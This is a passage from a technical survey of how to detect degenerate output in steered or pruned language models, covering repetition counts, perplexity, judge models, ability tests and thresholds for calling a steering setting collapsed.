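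Averages over completions can mislead. A mean seq-rep-4 of 0.10 might mean that every completion repeats a little or that one in ten does nothing but loop, and readers need the individual scores to tell which.

### Other choices that change the count

**Tokens or words.** Welleck and colleagues counted words, while many scripts count the model's own tokens because they are already available. Tokens are often shorter than words, so a token 4-gram covers less text. If a tokenizer split "Captain MacWhirr" into four tokens, every mention of him after the first would add a repeated 4-gram. Models also split text differently, so words are the safer unit for comparing models. Anyone counting words still has to decide how to handle capitals and punctuation, since a script that splits only at spaces treats "grew" and "grew," as different words.

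When n is small, the n-gram repetition rate reflects ordinary grammar as well as faults. In human-written Wikipedia text, Li and colleagues found that 4% of 2-grams were repeats, and Welleck and colleagues found that 0.6% of 4-grams were. A large n detects little except verbatim copying. It makes sense to report at least seq-rep-2 and seq-rep-4, because recycling tends to raise the first well before the second.

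Some generation tools forbid the model to write any n-gram twice, which can make the choice of n in a repetition score meaningless. When a tool blocks repeated 4-grams, seq-rep-4 is 0 however bad the text is. Welleck and colleagues point out that such blocking also removes repeats that a human writer would have used.

Welleck and colleagues counted repetition only within the continuation, leaving out the prompt. This is usually right, since a good summary has to reuse words from the article. But this count doesn't detect when a model copies its prompt word for word, because the copied text repeats nothing within the output. Perturbed models do copy earlier text, as in Hiraoka and Inui's example about steel sinks. A simple extra measure of this copying is the share of the continuation's n-grams that also occur in the prompt.

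**Lists, code and verse.** A song may end on a line sung three times, which is enough to trigger Holtzman and colleagues' rule. Recipes and instructions repeat headings and units, and program code is highly repetitive. It is better to count repetition in the unedited text and compare each setting with unperturbed completions of the same prompts, so that both include the legitimate repetition. Stripping out list markers and code blocks before counting would also remove some real failures, such as lists of placeholder text.

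### What loop rules missed on Qwen

The weakness of rules for consecutive repeats is easy to show on an invented sentence. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen showed how much it can matter in a real steering experiment. Their basic test for degenerate text calls a completion degenerate if at least one of three things is true:

- it has fewer than 20 characters, not counting blank space at either end;
- the same word occurs at least six times in a row, with only white space in between;
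- the same character occurs at least 21 times in a row.

They asked Qwen3-1.7B-Instruct eight questions about itself, such as whether it was sentient, and sampled 12 answers to each. Then they did the same with the "AI self-disclaimer" feature amplified at c = +500. The basic test flagged none of the 96 steered answers.

They also compared vocabulary variety in the two sets. Their diversity ratio divides the average type-token ratio in a setting by the average for unperturbed completions of the same prompts, so 1 means no change. The steered answers had a ratio of 0.46. As a stricter check on single completions, they called a text "intact" if it repeated no 5-gram and had a type-token ratio of at least 0.60. Only 12 of the 96 steered answers were intact, compared with 89 of the 96 unsteered ones. The typical fault was recycling, as when the model wrote that it pondered "the nature of self-examination"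 and then began to ponder it again.

The same comparison in other settings shows that a low flag rate can mean quite different things.

| Model and perturbation | Flagged by the basic test | Diversity ratio | Intact |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen, one feature, c = +500, questions about itself | 0% | 0.46 | 12.5% |
| Qwen, same feature, c = +1000 | 2.1% | 0.16 | 0% |
| Qwen, three features, c = +500, control tasks | 0% | 0.35 | 0% |
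| Gemma, one feature, c = −200, introspective questions | 0% | 0.98 | 88.9% |
| Gemma, same feature, c = +400 | 13.9% | 0.51 | 0% |
| Llama, one feature, c = +10, control tasks | 0% | 1.09 | 83.3% |

The figure of 0% was a fair description of the text in the Gemma setting at c = −200 and in the Llama setting, but it was badly wrong in the first and third rows. The first column alone is not enough to tell the two groups apart.

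The diversity ratio can also miss failures, so an experiment needs both kinds of check. When Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen suppressed all three Qwen features at c = −1000, the basic test flagged 31% of completions, but the diversity ratio was 0.95, close to normal. For one of the unrelated feature triples they used as controls, the test flagged 54% of completions and the ratio was 1.17, above normal. Near-empty answers could explain this, because an answer of two different words has a type-token ratio of 1. Word salad would also raise the ratio.

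Small details of a rule can also decide the result. The rule for repeated words allows only white space between them, so it would miss Welleck and colleagues' example of "Portuguese, Portuguese, Portuguese", which has commas between the words. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen found a similar failure when screening 50 features. One feature seemed to change the model's style without causing degenerate output, but inspection showed that its completions were single words or marks separated by commas. Their average type-token ratio was 0.09, compared with 0.62 before steering. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen then required a minimum share of letters and a minimum type-token ratio, which removed this feature from the results and affected no other.

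The figure of 12 in 96 depends on limits for "intact" that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen say they chose by inspection and did not calibrate against human ratings. The limit of 0.60 looks tight. Unperturbed Qwen completions in the screen averaged 0.62, and Gemma's coherent answers averaged between 0.66 and 0.68, so a slightly narrower vocabulary or a longer answer could push many sound completions below it. The test also works poorly for some tasks. Amplifying the philosophy feature at c = +500 left the control tasks with a diversity ratio of 0.92 and no flags, but only 16% of the completions counted as intact. The researchers explain that procedural answers contain lists, which repeat 5-grams by design.

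The fall from 89 to 12 is much harder to dismiss than the figure of 12 alone, because both sets answered the same questions and faced the same limits. The diversity ratio doesn't depend on a limit. A blind comparison also provides some support. Labellers compared steered and unsteered completions for ten settings that had passed the amended test, without knowing which were which, and described the steered set as looping or repetitive in eight. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen acknowledge that a check by human raters is still missing.

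They say detectors like their basic test are standard in the steering literature, and they trace them to Holtzman, Welleck and their colleagues. This is a little unfair to the older measures, because any text that repeats a 5-gram also repeats at least two 4-grams, so seq-rep-4 would have been above zero for every completion that failed the 5-gram check. The finding counts against rules that only look for one word or character repeated back to back, not against n-gram counts.

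### Fluent texts that are all alike

The measures so far apply to one completion at a time. A perturbation can also make separate completions resemble each other, even when each one reads well. In the Llama setting from the table, Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen amplified a feature associated with encyclopaedic talk about what AI can do. Words from its cluster, which includes "brain" and "consciousness", appeared in 80% of the soup recipes, 60% of the engine explanations and 50% of the tyre instructions. At half that strength, they appeared in none. The vocabulary within each text was slightly more varied than normal, so no count on single completions would have detected the problem.

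Self-BLEU measures this kind of sameness. BLEU comes from machine translation, where it scores a translation by how many of its n-grams occur in reference translations:

BLEU = B × (p₁ · p₂ · p₃ · p₄)^(1/4)

Here pₙ is the share of the text's n-grams that also occur in the references, with a cap on how often each may count, and B is a penalty for texts that are too short. Self-BLEU is the average BLEU score of the completions, each scored with all the others as references. It ranges from 0 to 1, and a higher score means the completions are more alike.

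Two invented completions, "the storm grew and the crew went below" and "the storm grew and the mate went below", each have a seq-rep-2 of 0 because neither repeats a 2-gram. They share 7 of 8 words, 5 of 7 2-grams, 3 of 6 3-grams and 2 of 5 4-grams. The product of these shares is 0.125, and its fourth root gives a self-BLEU of 0.59.

Holtzman and colleagues took 1,000 of their GPT-2 texts and compared each with the other 4,999. Self-BLEU was 0.50 for greedy decoding, 0.32 for top-p sampling and 0.31 for human text. Sampling from the full vocabulary scored below human text, at 0.28, but produced the least coherent texts. A perturbed model's score should therefore stay close to the unperturbed value, and a drop below it is not an improvement. The number of completions also has to stay the same, because any given n-gram is more likely to occur in a larger set of references.

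A quicker method is to pool all the completions in a setting and compute one score for the pool. The two storm sentences contain ten 4-grams, eight of them different, so their pooled distinct-4 is 0.80. The compression ratio can be pooled in the same way by joining the texts. Pooling mixes two problems, though, because a loop inside a single completion lowers the pooled score just as resemblance between completions does. Counting how many different n-grams occur in more than one completion (two of the eight here) avoids this. The order of the texts also affects the gzip ratio, because gzip searches back only about 32,000 characters, and a hundred answers of a few paragraphs each are together far longer than that.

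Measuring how similar a model's answers to one prompt are requires sampling, because greedy decoding gives the same answer every time. Greedy completions can still be informative when compared across prompts. For instance, answers to unrelated questions should converge when the perturbation is very strong.

The most direct evidence on steering comes from Deshpande, Giyahchi and colleagues (2026), in *Activation Steering for Synthetic Data Generation*. They steered models to write toxic, false or sycophantic text for training classifiers that detect such text. Near-copies of one reply make poor training data, so variety across the set mattered more than in most steering work. They steered OLMo-2 models with 7 and 32 billion parameters towards four such concepts, using four kinds of steering vector at ten strengths. For each of the 320 settings, they generated one completion of up to 256 tokens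 for each of 100 prompts.

They measured variety within a completion with MTLD, roughly the number of words a text can run before its type-token ratio falls below a fixed level. They measured variety across a set of completions with 4-gram diversity and the inverse of the compression ratio. Within completions, variety tended to fall as steering got stronger, but for two of the four concepts the correlation with strength was close to zero. Across sets, the correlation between steering strength and the compression measure was strongly negative in seven of the eight combinations of model and concept, reaching −0.93.

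The correlations don't support the conclusion by Deshpande and colleagues that steering harms variety across a set more severely than variety within a text. A correlation measures how consistently two things move together, not how far one of them falls. Each correlation within completions also used 1,000 single texts, while each correlation across sets used only ten points, one per strength. Averaging reduces noise, which raises the correlation. If the trend across strengths has a standard deviation of 1 and single texts scatter around it with a standard deviation of 10, the correlation is 0.10 for single texts and 0.71 for averages of 100. A fair comparison would average MTLD at each strength and report both declines as a percentage of the unsteered value.

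Differences in text length also bias these measures. As steering got stronger, the smaller model's answers mostly became shorter and the larger model's became longer. Deshpande and colleagues cut the texts in each set to the set's median length before computing the pooled measures, but they admit that this only reduces the bias. Strongly and weakly steered sets still differ in length after the cut because each set has its own median. Shorter texts leave less to compress, which might explain the one exception to the pattern, sycophancy in the 7-billion-parameter model, where variety seemed to rise with steering strength (a correlation of +0.73). Cutting the texts in every set to the same length would be safer.

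The finding that stronger steering makes a set of answers more alike is still plausible, and it appeared in both models. How much it matters in practice is less certain. For the smaller model, Deshpande and colleagues trained classifiers on the steered text and checked which measurements predicted how well the classifiers worked. Adding 4-gram diversity to a combined score for steering success and coherence raised the correlation with classifier quality from 0.38 to 0.43 for sycophancy. For unfaithful summaries, the correlation rose from −0.05 to 0.27, which could still be chance with only 28 settings.

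## What repetition counts miss: likelihood, judge models and ability tests

A repetition count can't detect word salad, an answer that stops after two words, or a fluent paragraph about the wrong subject. To find these failures, researchers measure how likely the text is under a language model, use another model to judge it, or test what the perturbed model can still do. These methods also make errors. For example, a likelihood measure can score a loop above good prose.

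### Two different losses

Loss here means cross-entropy, and perplexity is its exponential. Papers on perturbation use both words for two quite different measurements:

loss on ordinary text = average of −log p_α(x_t | x_<t)

loss of the output = average of −log p₀(y_t | y_<t)

Here x is text written by people and y is text generated by the perturbed model. The probabilities p_α come from the perturbed model and p₀ from the unperturbed one, although some researchers use a larger model in place of the unperturbed one. The first measurement therefore evaluates how well the perturbed model predicts human text, while the second evaluates the text it generates. The web-text curves that levelled off at large steering strengths and the perplexities after the removal of super weights were both measurements of the first kind.

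Loss on ordinary text requires no sampling and detects severe damage well. It can miss looping, because the model predicts each next word from human-written text and never has to continue its own mistakes. It can also rise harmlessly, for example when a model steered towards joy gets worse at predicting text about tax law.

A related check compares the next-token probabilities before and after the perturbation. One common form is the KL divergence:

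KL = Σ p₀(i) · log(p₀(i) / p_α(i))

KL divergence is 0 when the two sets of probabilities are identical. *STEERINGSAFETY* (Siu, Crispino and colleagues, 2025) used a KL check to choose steering settings, computed at the last token position on a set of ordinary instructions. (The paper describes discarding settings with a divergence *below* 0.1, which is presumably a slip, since that would keep the damaged ones.) If that position is the end of the prompt, the check covers only the first token of the answer and cannot detect a loop that begins fifty tokens later.

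### Loops look good and surprises look bad

The loss an intact model assigns to an output can fail to show that the text is broken. Nonsense should raise the loss, but repeating it lowers the average, because an intact model also copies and so predicts a loop very well. Suppose a steered model writes 20 strange tokens with a loss of 3 each and then repeats them nine times with a loss of 0.02 per token. The average loss is 0.32, which happens to match the figure for unsteered answers in one of the experiments below.

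*Perplexity from PLM Is Unreliable for Evaluating Text Quality* (2022) found that repeating just the last token of a text once lowered its perplexity, and that repeating the whole text lowered it much further. Some of that drop comes from length, because longer texts tend to have lower perplexity anyway. *Towards Unifying Interpretability and Control* (2024) scored perturbed text with Llama-3.1-8B and found that perplexity did not correspond to coherence. The paper attributes this to highly repetitive text and does not rely on the perplexity results.

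Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen provide the most useful recent figures. They steered three features together in Qwen and computed the loss of its output under the unsteered model. The last column gives the share of completions that failed their basic test.

| Strength c | Loss | Multiple of the unsteered loss | Failed the basic test |
|---|---|---|---|
| −1500 | 3.29 | 10.3 | 51.4% |
| −1000 | 1.04 | 3.3 | 30.6% |
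| −500 | 1.41 | 4.4 | 4.2% |
| 0 | 0.32 | 1 | 0% |
| +500 | 1.84 | 5.8 | 0% |
| +1000 | 1.33 | 4.2 | 100% |

In the −500 row, the setting with the "Tomato Vc. 100+" recipe, the loss detected a problem that the basic test mostly missed: it was 4.4 times normal. However, the loss falls as the steering gets stronger, both from −500 to −1000 and from +500 to +1000, while many more completions fail the basic test. At +1000 every completion failed, yet the loss was lower than at −500.

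Multiples of a loss are also easy to misread. When the loss rises from 0.32 to 1.41, it is 4.4 times as high, but perplexity only triples, from 1.4 to 4.1. The unsteered loss of 0.32 is so low because the model is scoring its own output. A limit of twice the baseline loss would be strict here but very loose for human text, where the loss starts much higher.

The same researchers had chosen that limit in advance as one of the coherence checks for their screen of 50 features. The feature that produced comma-separated words passed this check, with a loss only 1.3 times normal. The "AI self-disclaimer" feature at c = +500, which replaced Qwen's usual disclaimers with a contemplative voice, failed it with a loss 6.8 times normal. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen conclude that the criterion "runs backwards", because recycled phrases are easier to predict than a real change of register.

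The first half of that conclusion is well supported. The second half is plausible, since an unsteered model rarely writes in the new voice, but their example is weak evidence for it. When the questions were about the model itself, most of the contemplative answers recycled phrases. The setting was also one of the ten in their blind comparison, and every verifier who later reviewed it called the steered text degenerate, though they had been told to reject by default. The other setting they cite, with a loss 7.3 times normal, failed the same review. The limit may therefore have correctly excluded both settings. A better test would use Gemma at c = −200, where the model began to speak as "we" and most answers stayed intact.

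Giving the reference model a system prompt for the desired behaviour can help avoid penalising an intended change of style. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* computes the loss of steered text under an unsteered model with such a prompt. With a prompt for compassion, for example, compassionate text should have a lower loss. A loop would still have a low loss, so it also helps to plot the loss by token position. In the example with the 20 strange tokens, the average loss looks normal, but the plot would show it falling almost to zero at the first repeat and staying there.

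### What judge prompts ask for

A judge model reads a completion and scores or labels it according to written instructions. It can detect problems that no count can, such as a completion that answers a different question from the one asked. But the meaning of its scores depends on the instructions, which differ even among scores that are all called "coherence".

AxBench, a 2025 benchmark for steering methods, uses GPT-4o-mini to give three separate scores from 0 to 2, for the target concept, relevance to the instruction, and fluency. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* (2026) uses the same judge and prompts. *Sweep Less, Steer More* (2026) treats a fluency score of 1 or above as acceptable.

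Scales from 1 to 5 differ in how fully they define each score. *Probabilistic Concept-Aware Steering for Trustworthy LLM Inference* (2026) gives an example that describes only the two ends, "incomprehensible" and "excellent". Wei and colleagues described every level for their *Typhoon* passages. A 3 is stiff or uneven prose, a 2 is frequently disjointed or repetitive, and a 1 is fragmented, looping or nonsensical. A 5 "reads like published literary fiction", which suits Conrad but not practical writing such as instructions.

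The best-known prompt with a 0 to 100 scale comes from *Persona Vectors* (2025), and *Steer Like the LLM* (2026) reprints it. A score of 0 means the text isn't valid English, 50 means the answer rambles but kind of makes sense, and 100 means the answer shows clear understanding and "contains no hallucinations". The prompt also allows a completely incorrect answer to score 100. A judge can hardly follow both instructions when a fluent answer contains an invented fact, so the answer's score may depend on the judge.

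Two other prompts that score coherence from 0 to 100 define it differently. *ORBIT* (2026) shows the judge both the question and the answer, and asks about grammar, internal consistency and responsiveness to the question. *Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* asks about fluency, structure and grammar. A well-written soup recipe given in answer to a question about a flat tyre should score badly under the first definition and well under the second. A coherence score of 80 is therefore hard to interpret without the prompt that produced it.

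In the second of these papers, the judge also compared pairs of answers to the same prompt and picked the better one. This guards against an uneven rating scale, but it only ranks the settings, so a setting can come first even if all of them produce broken output.

A judge may also return no score. In the *Typhoon* sweep for calm and storm, the judge returned no score for any continuation at some of the strongest steering settings. Wei and colleagues excluded those settings, which is fine for choosing a usable strength. But dropping unrated texts from a chart of average coherence would remove the worst ones and make strong steering look safer than it is, so they should be counted as failures.

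### How well judges agree with people

In the widely cited AxBench check, five people each scored 30 steered texts, all from one layer of Gemma-2-9B. *Does Steering Break Your Model?* reports that the people's scores correlated with each other at 0.57 and with the judge's at 0.58. The judge agreed with people about as well as they agreed with each other, but that is a low standard, because a correlation of 0.57 means that one person's scores account for only about a third of the variation in another's. This much disagreement suggests that the instructions or the three-point scale leave too much open to interpretation.

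*MetaSteer* (2026) reports an agreement of about 0.70 between GPT-4o-mini and one postgraduate student on 50 texts. The statistic, ICC(3,1), ignores any constant difference between raters, as a correlation does, so a judge that rated every text one point too high could still get a perfect score. Such an offset hardly affects a comparison of two settings, but it matters a lot for a rule such as "discard anything below 50".

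Labels may be easier to agree on than scores. *When is Your LLM Steerable?* (2026) had GPT-5-nano sort steered answers into under-steered, successful and over-steered. In its example, the prompt is "What is machine learning?" and the target behaviour is to use emojis. The successful answer includes one, and the over-steered answer is mostly a string of them. Three people labelled 600 of the texts, and their agreement with the judge, measured by Cohen's kappa, was 0.83. Kappa corrects for agreement by luck:

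κ = (p_o − p_e) / (1 − p_e)

where p_o is the observed agreement and p_e the agreement expected by chance. If the three labels were equally common, 0.83 would correspond to agreement on 89% of the texts. This is the strongest of the human checks described here, although the agreement on clear loops may be higher than on borderline cases.

Other checks answer narrower questions:

- *The Cylindrical Representation Hypothesis for Language Model Steering* (2026) reports that its judge matched one human annotator on 94% of texts, but the check concerned the presence of the target concept, not the quality of the writing.
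- *Enhancing Instruction Following of LLMs via Activation Steering with Dynamic Rejection* (2026) had ten annotators rate answers to 50 prompts without knowing which method had produced them. It compared average ratings per method, which supports a ranking of methods but doesn't validate a verdict on any single text.
- *ORBIT* compared two judges from different companies, GPT-4o-mini and Claude Sonnet 4.6, whose coherence scores correlated at 0.86. Two models can share a mistake, so their agreement can't replace a check by people.
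- Wei and colleagues had their coherence judge rate 259 passages of Conrad's own *Typhoon*, which averaged 4.91 out of 5. A judge that gave every text a 5 would have done even better.

The errors of a judge matter most when few texts are broken. Suppose it flags 90% of broken texts and 5% of good ones. If 40% of completions are broken, it flags 39%, which is almost exactly right. If 2% are broken, it flags 6.7%, and most of those are good texts. With s for the share of broken texts flagged and f for the share of good texts flagged, the correction is

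true rate = (flagged rate − f) / (s − f)

For the second case this gives (0.067 − 0.05) / 0.85, or 2%. To estimate s and f, people have to label a sample that contains plenty of both broken and unbroken text. A random sample from gentle settings would contain hardly any broken text.

### The judge in the *Typhoon* study

Wei and colleagues ran the largest judge-based count of degenerate text discussed here, covering about 144,000 passages. One call to Gemini 3.1 Flash Lite decided whether a passage was degenerate, and a second call either sorted each flagged passage into narrative drift, incoherent language or assistant behaviour, or withdrew the flag. The instructions list things not to flag, including violent scenes, old-fashioned style, recurring mentions of wind and waves, and sentences cut off at the edges of a passage. This is good practice because, without such guidance, a judge might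 well mistake a storm scene written in broken sentences for a malfunction.

In runs with one step per paragraph of the novella, the judge flagged 50% of passages without steering, 65% with ordinary steering, 58% with adaptive steering, and 44% when a prompt described the desired weather. Adaptive steering generates several steered candidates and keeps the one closest to the target.

Even the 15 points that ordinary steering added don't transfer to other experiments, because the model was continuing its own output for 529 steps. As a rough illustration, if each passage depended only on whether the text before it was clean or broken, the measured chances of a clean continuation (82% after clean text, 28% after broken text) would leave 39% of passages broken in the long run. If steering lowered both chances by ten points, the broken share would rise by 22 points, to 61%, because broken text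 makes further broken text more likely.

The repetition penalty of 1.2 probably also changed the mix of failures. It would have suppressed some loops. It also lowers the score of every word already used, so it may have pushed the model away from the names of Conrad's characters and towards invented ones. Without the penalty, drift might be less common and looping more common.

The judge's flags are also uncertain. To collect clean examples for training a detector, Wei and colleagues took passages that the judge had not flagged, screened them with fixed rules, and used a second model, Claude Sonnet 5, to check for concrete faults. The second model rejected 140 of 501 (28%), compared with 11% to 16% of the candidates in the three degenerate classes. The first judge may have missed more failures than it falsely reported, or the second may have been stricter. A hand audit removed 49 more passages,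 but in the study's main human validation, the artist rated 182 passages for how stormy they were, not whether they were broken. The judge also read each passage separately, so it could not detect one that repeated the passage before it.

### When a classifier rewards broken text

Wei and colleagues also trained probes, small classifiers that take the model's internal activity as input, to detect degenerate text. A version trained with only clean model output as its "good" examples classified 70% of Conrad's prose as degenerate. To correct this, they added Conrad's paragraphs to the good examples.

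The more serious error appeared in their sweep of vectors meant to steer the model away from broken text. The probe scored strong steering in the middle layers as successful from every starting passage, but the judge rated fewer continuations as clean as the strength rose. The steering probably moved the model's activity in the direction the probe measures without improving the writing.

An automatic classifier can count degenerate text as a success when it tests for a feature that such text has, or for the absence of a feature that such text lacks. Siu and colleagues, for instance, scored sycophancy as the share of answers that do not show it. An empty answer is not sycophantic, so it would count as good behaviour unless the judge had a way to reject it.

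### Why a model can pass a test and fail to write

Ability tests measure whether a perturbed model can still recall facts or reason. Most use multiple-choice questions, which are quick to score but require the model to generate almost no text.

Suppose an intact model, asked for the capital of Australia, answers "Canberra" with probability 0.7. After a perturbation, its most likely answer is a meaningless filler word, with probability 0.4, while "Canberra" has 0.03, "Sydney" 0.01 and "Perth" 0.002. A multiple-choice test that compares only the three cities still marks the model correct, because "Canberra" is the most likely of them. With greedy decoding, the model writes the filler word instead.

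*The Benchmark Illusion* (2026) tested this on pruned models. It used questions that the intact model could answer both freely and by choosing from a list. The dissociation rate is the share of these questions that the pruned model could answer only from the list. Pruned models often lost the ability to answer freely before the ability to choose from a list. The rate can include lucky guesses.

Multiple-choice accuracy can stay high while scores on tests that require written answers fall sharply. *What We Keep of What We Forget* (2026) removed a quarter of the experts from several mixture-of-experts models, and every model kept more than 90% of its multiple-choice accuracy. But one of them, OLMoE, kept only 5% of its score on GSM8K, a set of school mathematics problems that require written working, and none of its score on HumanEval, a programming test.

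Guessing explains only a small part of that gap. If accuracy on four-option questions falls from 60% to 54%, the model has kept 90% of its score but only 29 of its 35 points above chance, or 83%. After correcting for guessing in this way, the pruned models kept between 79% and 93%.

The rest is probably due to answer length. If a perturbation gives each token an independent 1% chance of an error that ruins the answer, a one-token answer avoids such an error 99% of the time and a 200-token answer 13% of the time. Real errors are not independent and don't always ruin the answer, but a loop does have more chances to start in a longer answer.

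The choice of test can also change which method looks better. In *What We Keep of What We Forget*, two ways of replacing the experts lost to 25% pruning in the Moonlight model were indistinguishable on multiple-choice questions, but only one raised the GSM8K score, by ten points.

Steering studies have the same weakness. Siu and colleagues steered three models and found that scores on two multiple-choice reasoning tests changed by less than 2% on average, while measures of social behaviour and moral judgement changed by more than 10% in Llama-3.1-8B. They had also used the KL check to exclude some settings beforehand, so the most damaging ones may not have been tested. These stable reasoning scores are weak evidence that the steered models could still write a good page.

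The reverse failure also occurs, where the text reads well and only a test with a known answer exposes the problem. With one of the replacement methods, Moonlight wrote programs that were valid in form but called functions that don't exist. Steered summaries that invent happy events are another example. A low score can also result from the format of the answer. If the scoring script searches for the letter of the right option, a model steered to be chatty may give the right answer in words and get no credit.

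### Length and early stopping

The length of a completion and the reason it ended are easy to record. A model normally stops by producing an end marker, but one stuck in a loop may never produce it and will run into the token limit. An unusual number of completions that hit the limit is a sign of looping, and an unusual number of very short ones is a sign of early stopping.

Both signals need a comparison with α = 0. Intact models also hit a 256-token limit when they explain how a car engine works, so hitting it there does not indicate collapse. "Yes" is a complete answer to some questions, but Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen's rule would count it as degenerate because it has fewer than 20 characters. Length must be measured on the raw output. Wei and colleagues trimmed each passage to its last complete sentence, which is reasonable for a story but can remove part of a loop that contains no full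 stop.

### Which instrument finds which failure

The table assumes that the judge is given the prompt and instructions that mention the failure. "Loss" means the output's loss under the unperturbed model. The entries combine the evidence above with reasoning about how each instrument works, because no study has compared all the instruments on the same texts.

| Form of failure | Repetition counts | Loss | Judge | Length | Test with written answers |
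|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Single-word loop | Yes | No, often looks healthy | Yes | Often hits the limit | Yes |
| Phrase loop | Yes, with n-grams | No, often looks healthy | Yes | Often hits the limit | Yes |
| Phrase recycling | Partly, best with short n-grams and vocabulary | Unreliable | Usually | No | Sometimes |
| Word salad | No | Yes, high | Yes | No | Yes |
| Placeholder text | Only if the filler repeats | High for invented codes, low for repeated filler | Yes | No | Yes |
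| Early stopping | No | Unreliable | Yes, if it rates empty answers | Yes | Yes |
| Drift or assistant talk | No | Unreliable | Yes | No | Sometimes |
| Fluent invented facts | No | Unreliable | Only if it checks facts | No | Yes, if the test covers those facts |

Repetition counts, length and a judge are a sensible minimum because they cover every row except the last. For each completion, researchers should save the raw length and the reason it ended, and compute seq-rep-2, seq-rep-4 and the type-token ratio over a fixed number of words. The judge should rate the language and the relevance to the prompt separately, and the published report should include the judge's full instructions. Researchers must do all of this for the unperturbed model too.

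People should then label perhaps 100 completions, a good share of them broken, without knowing which setting produced each one. If they agree with the judge on 90, the 95% confidence interval for the true agreement runs from about 83% to 94%. That is narrow enough to identify a bad judge but too wide to distinguish between two good ones.

Measuring loss as well as repetition is useful when placeholder text or word salad is likely, provided that both unusually low and unusually high values count as suspicious. Anyone who claims that a perturbation leaves the model's abilities intact also needs a test that makes the model write out its answers.

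## Deciding that a setting has collapsed

A setting's degeneration rate depends on the perturbation, the prompts, the length of the answers and the test for degeneration. Two researchers who steer the same model with the same vector can therefore disagree about whether it has collapsed. Most remedies for this disagreement have to be applied before the sweep, because it is hard to choose a threshold impartially after seeing the results.

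### Fix the prompts, the length limit and the decoding

Every steering strength should be tested on the same prompts, since a change of wording can affect the rate of degenerate answers as much as a change of strength. Sharma, Dlugosz and colleagues (2026), in *Defense-in-Depth for LLMs*, steered four models towards or away from sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's mistaken beliefs. They tried five ways of handling stored notes about the user in the prompt. With Llama 3.1 8B at α = −6, the share of degenerate answers ranged from 25% to 57%, depending only on how the prompt handled the notes.

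A loop has more chances to start in a longer answer, so a short length limit can hide a collapse. If the limit differs between tasks, one task can look more fragile than another.

A repetition penalty can hide loops completely, because a text that would have looped may turn into word salad or drift instead. If the test measures only repetition, the setting then seems not to have collapsed. The penalty should be off unless the question is how the model behaves with it on.

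Greedy decoding gives one completion per prompt, so a larger sample requires more prompts. Sampling can give many completions per prompt, but these add less information than the same number of completions from different prompts.

### Measure the unperturbed rate

Without a run at α = 0, there is no way to tell how much of the broken text the perturbation caused. In the *Typhoon* study, Wei and colleagues found that half of the passages were degenerate before any steering, so the unsteered model would have counted as collapsed under a 20% limit. For a task like that, it makes more sense to limit the increase over the unperturbed rate.

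The unperturbed completions are also a good check on the test. If the test flags 15% of them and a reader finds nothing wrong with the flagged ones, it is too strict for the task.

### Scale the strength to the residual stream

A perturbation's raw strength is hard to interpret without knowing the length of the residual stream it is added to. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen measured the stream's average length over their prompts and found about 1,577 in Qwen3-1.7B, 772 in Gemma-2-2B and 35 in Llama-3.1-8B. A vector of length 10 is less than 1% of the average length in Qwen3-1.7B but more than a quarter of it in Llama-3.1-8B.

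They chose a different range of strengths for each model, up to ±1000, ±400 and ±10. These limits are 0.63, 0.52 and 0.29 of the stream's length. Their basic test flagged none of the 420 completions in the main Llama sweep, but the perturbation was less than half as large, relative to the stream, as the largest one on Qwen. Suppressing the same Llama feature more strongly, at about half the stream's length, broke some completions.

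The measured length of the stream also depends on which tokens are averaged. In Qwen, the average length was 1,577 over the prompt but only about 840 over the generated text, so a strength of 1000 is 63% of the first average and 119% of the second. The prompt average includes the opening tokens, where some models have massive activations, and these may explain part of the gap. The median length at generated tokens, taken from unperturbed completions, would be a safer unit for strength.

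The stream also usually gets longer with depth, which may be one reason early layers seem so fragile. In a follow-up test on 60 questions, Sharma and colleagues applied vectors of the same length at eight depths in each model. At every depth up to layer 16, between 62% and 100% of answers were degenerate, compared with 0% to 32% at layer 20 and 0% to 3% at the deepest layer they tested. Without the stream's length at each layer, one can't tell how much of this difference comes from the layer itself and how much from the perturbation's size relative to the stream.

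### Sweep both signs

A model can tolerate a large push in one direction but break under an equally large push in the opposite direction. One of the Qwen features that Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tested, labelled "metaphysical questions", caused no failures on the basic test at a strength of −1000 but a failure rate of 88.9% at +1000. Testing only negative strengths would have missed these failures.

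It is hard to predict which sign will do more damage. Izawa and colleagues found that coherence in Qwen2.5-7B and Llama-3.1-8B fell earlier and more steeply when they amplified a personality trait than when they suppressed it. But in the sycophancy experiment, Llama-3.1-8B broke more often at −6 than at +6. Riegler and Torpmann-Hagen tried to predict the more damaging sign from how often the unsteered model showed the behaviour, and were right for one of three models.

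### Test each completion

The test of form has to come before any measurement of the target behaviour. For the "metaphysical questions" feature, the share of completions with philosophical vocabulary was 48.6% at zero, 51.4% at +500 and 1.4% at +1000. The share fell at +1000 because most completions were word loops or strings of unrelated words, which left hardly any vocabulary to measure. Without the test of form, the drop could be mistaken for the feature reversing its effect at high strength.

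A rule for back-to-back repeats needs to be used with an n-gram count or a measure of vocabulary. Sharma and colleagues' test, which covers more than most, flags answers of fewer than 20 characters, answers dominated by one token or short phrase, and long answers with little variety.

They also recorded separately how many answers reached the 512-token limit. For Phi-3.5 Mini, 87% to 92% of answers did so at α = 20 and above, yet fewer than 2% were degenerate at α = 20, because the model was writing long but coherent answers. Counting every cut-off answer as broken would have misclassified α = 20 as a collapsed setting.

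*Can Activation Steering Capture Multidimensional Authorship Style?* (2026) rejects a text as truncated only if it reaches the length limit and the model also gives the end marker a very low probability at that point. This test keeps answers that were about to finish, but it would reject a good answer that still had three paragraphs to go.

### Put an interval around the rate

The degeneration rate is the number of degenerate completions divided by the number of all completions, and it needs an interval. A common choice is the Wilson interval, which behaves sensibly when the rate is close to 0 or 1. For a measured rate p from n completions, its limits are

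(p + z²/2n ± z · √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

with z = 1.96 for 95% confidence. When no completion is degenerate, the lower limit is 0 and the upper limit simplifies to z²/(n + z²).

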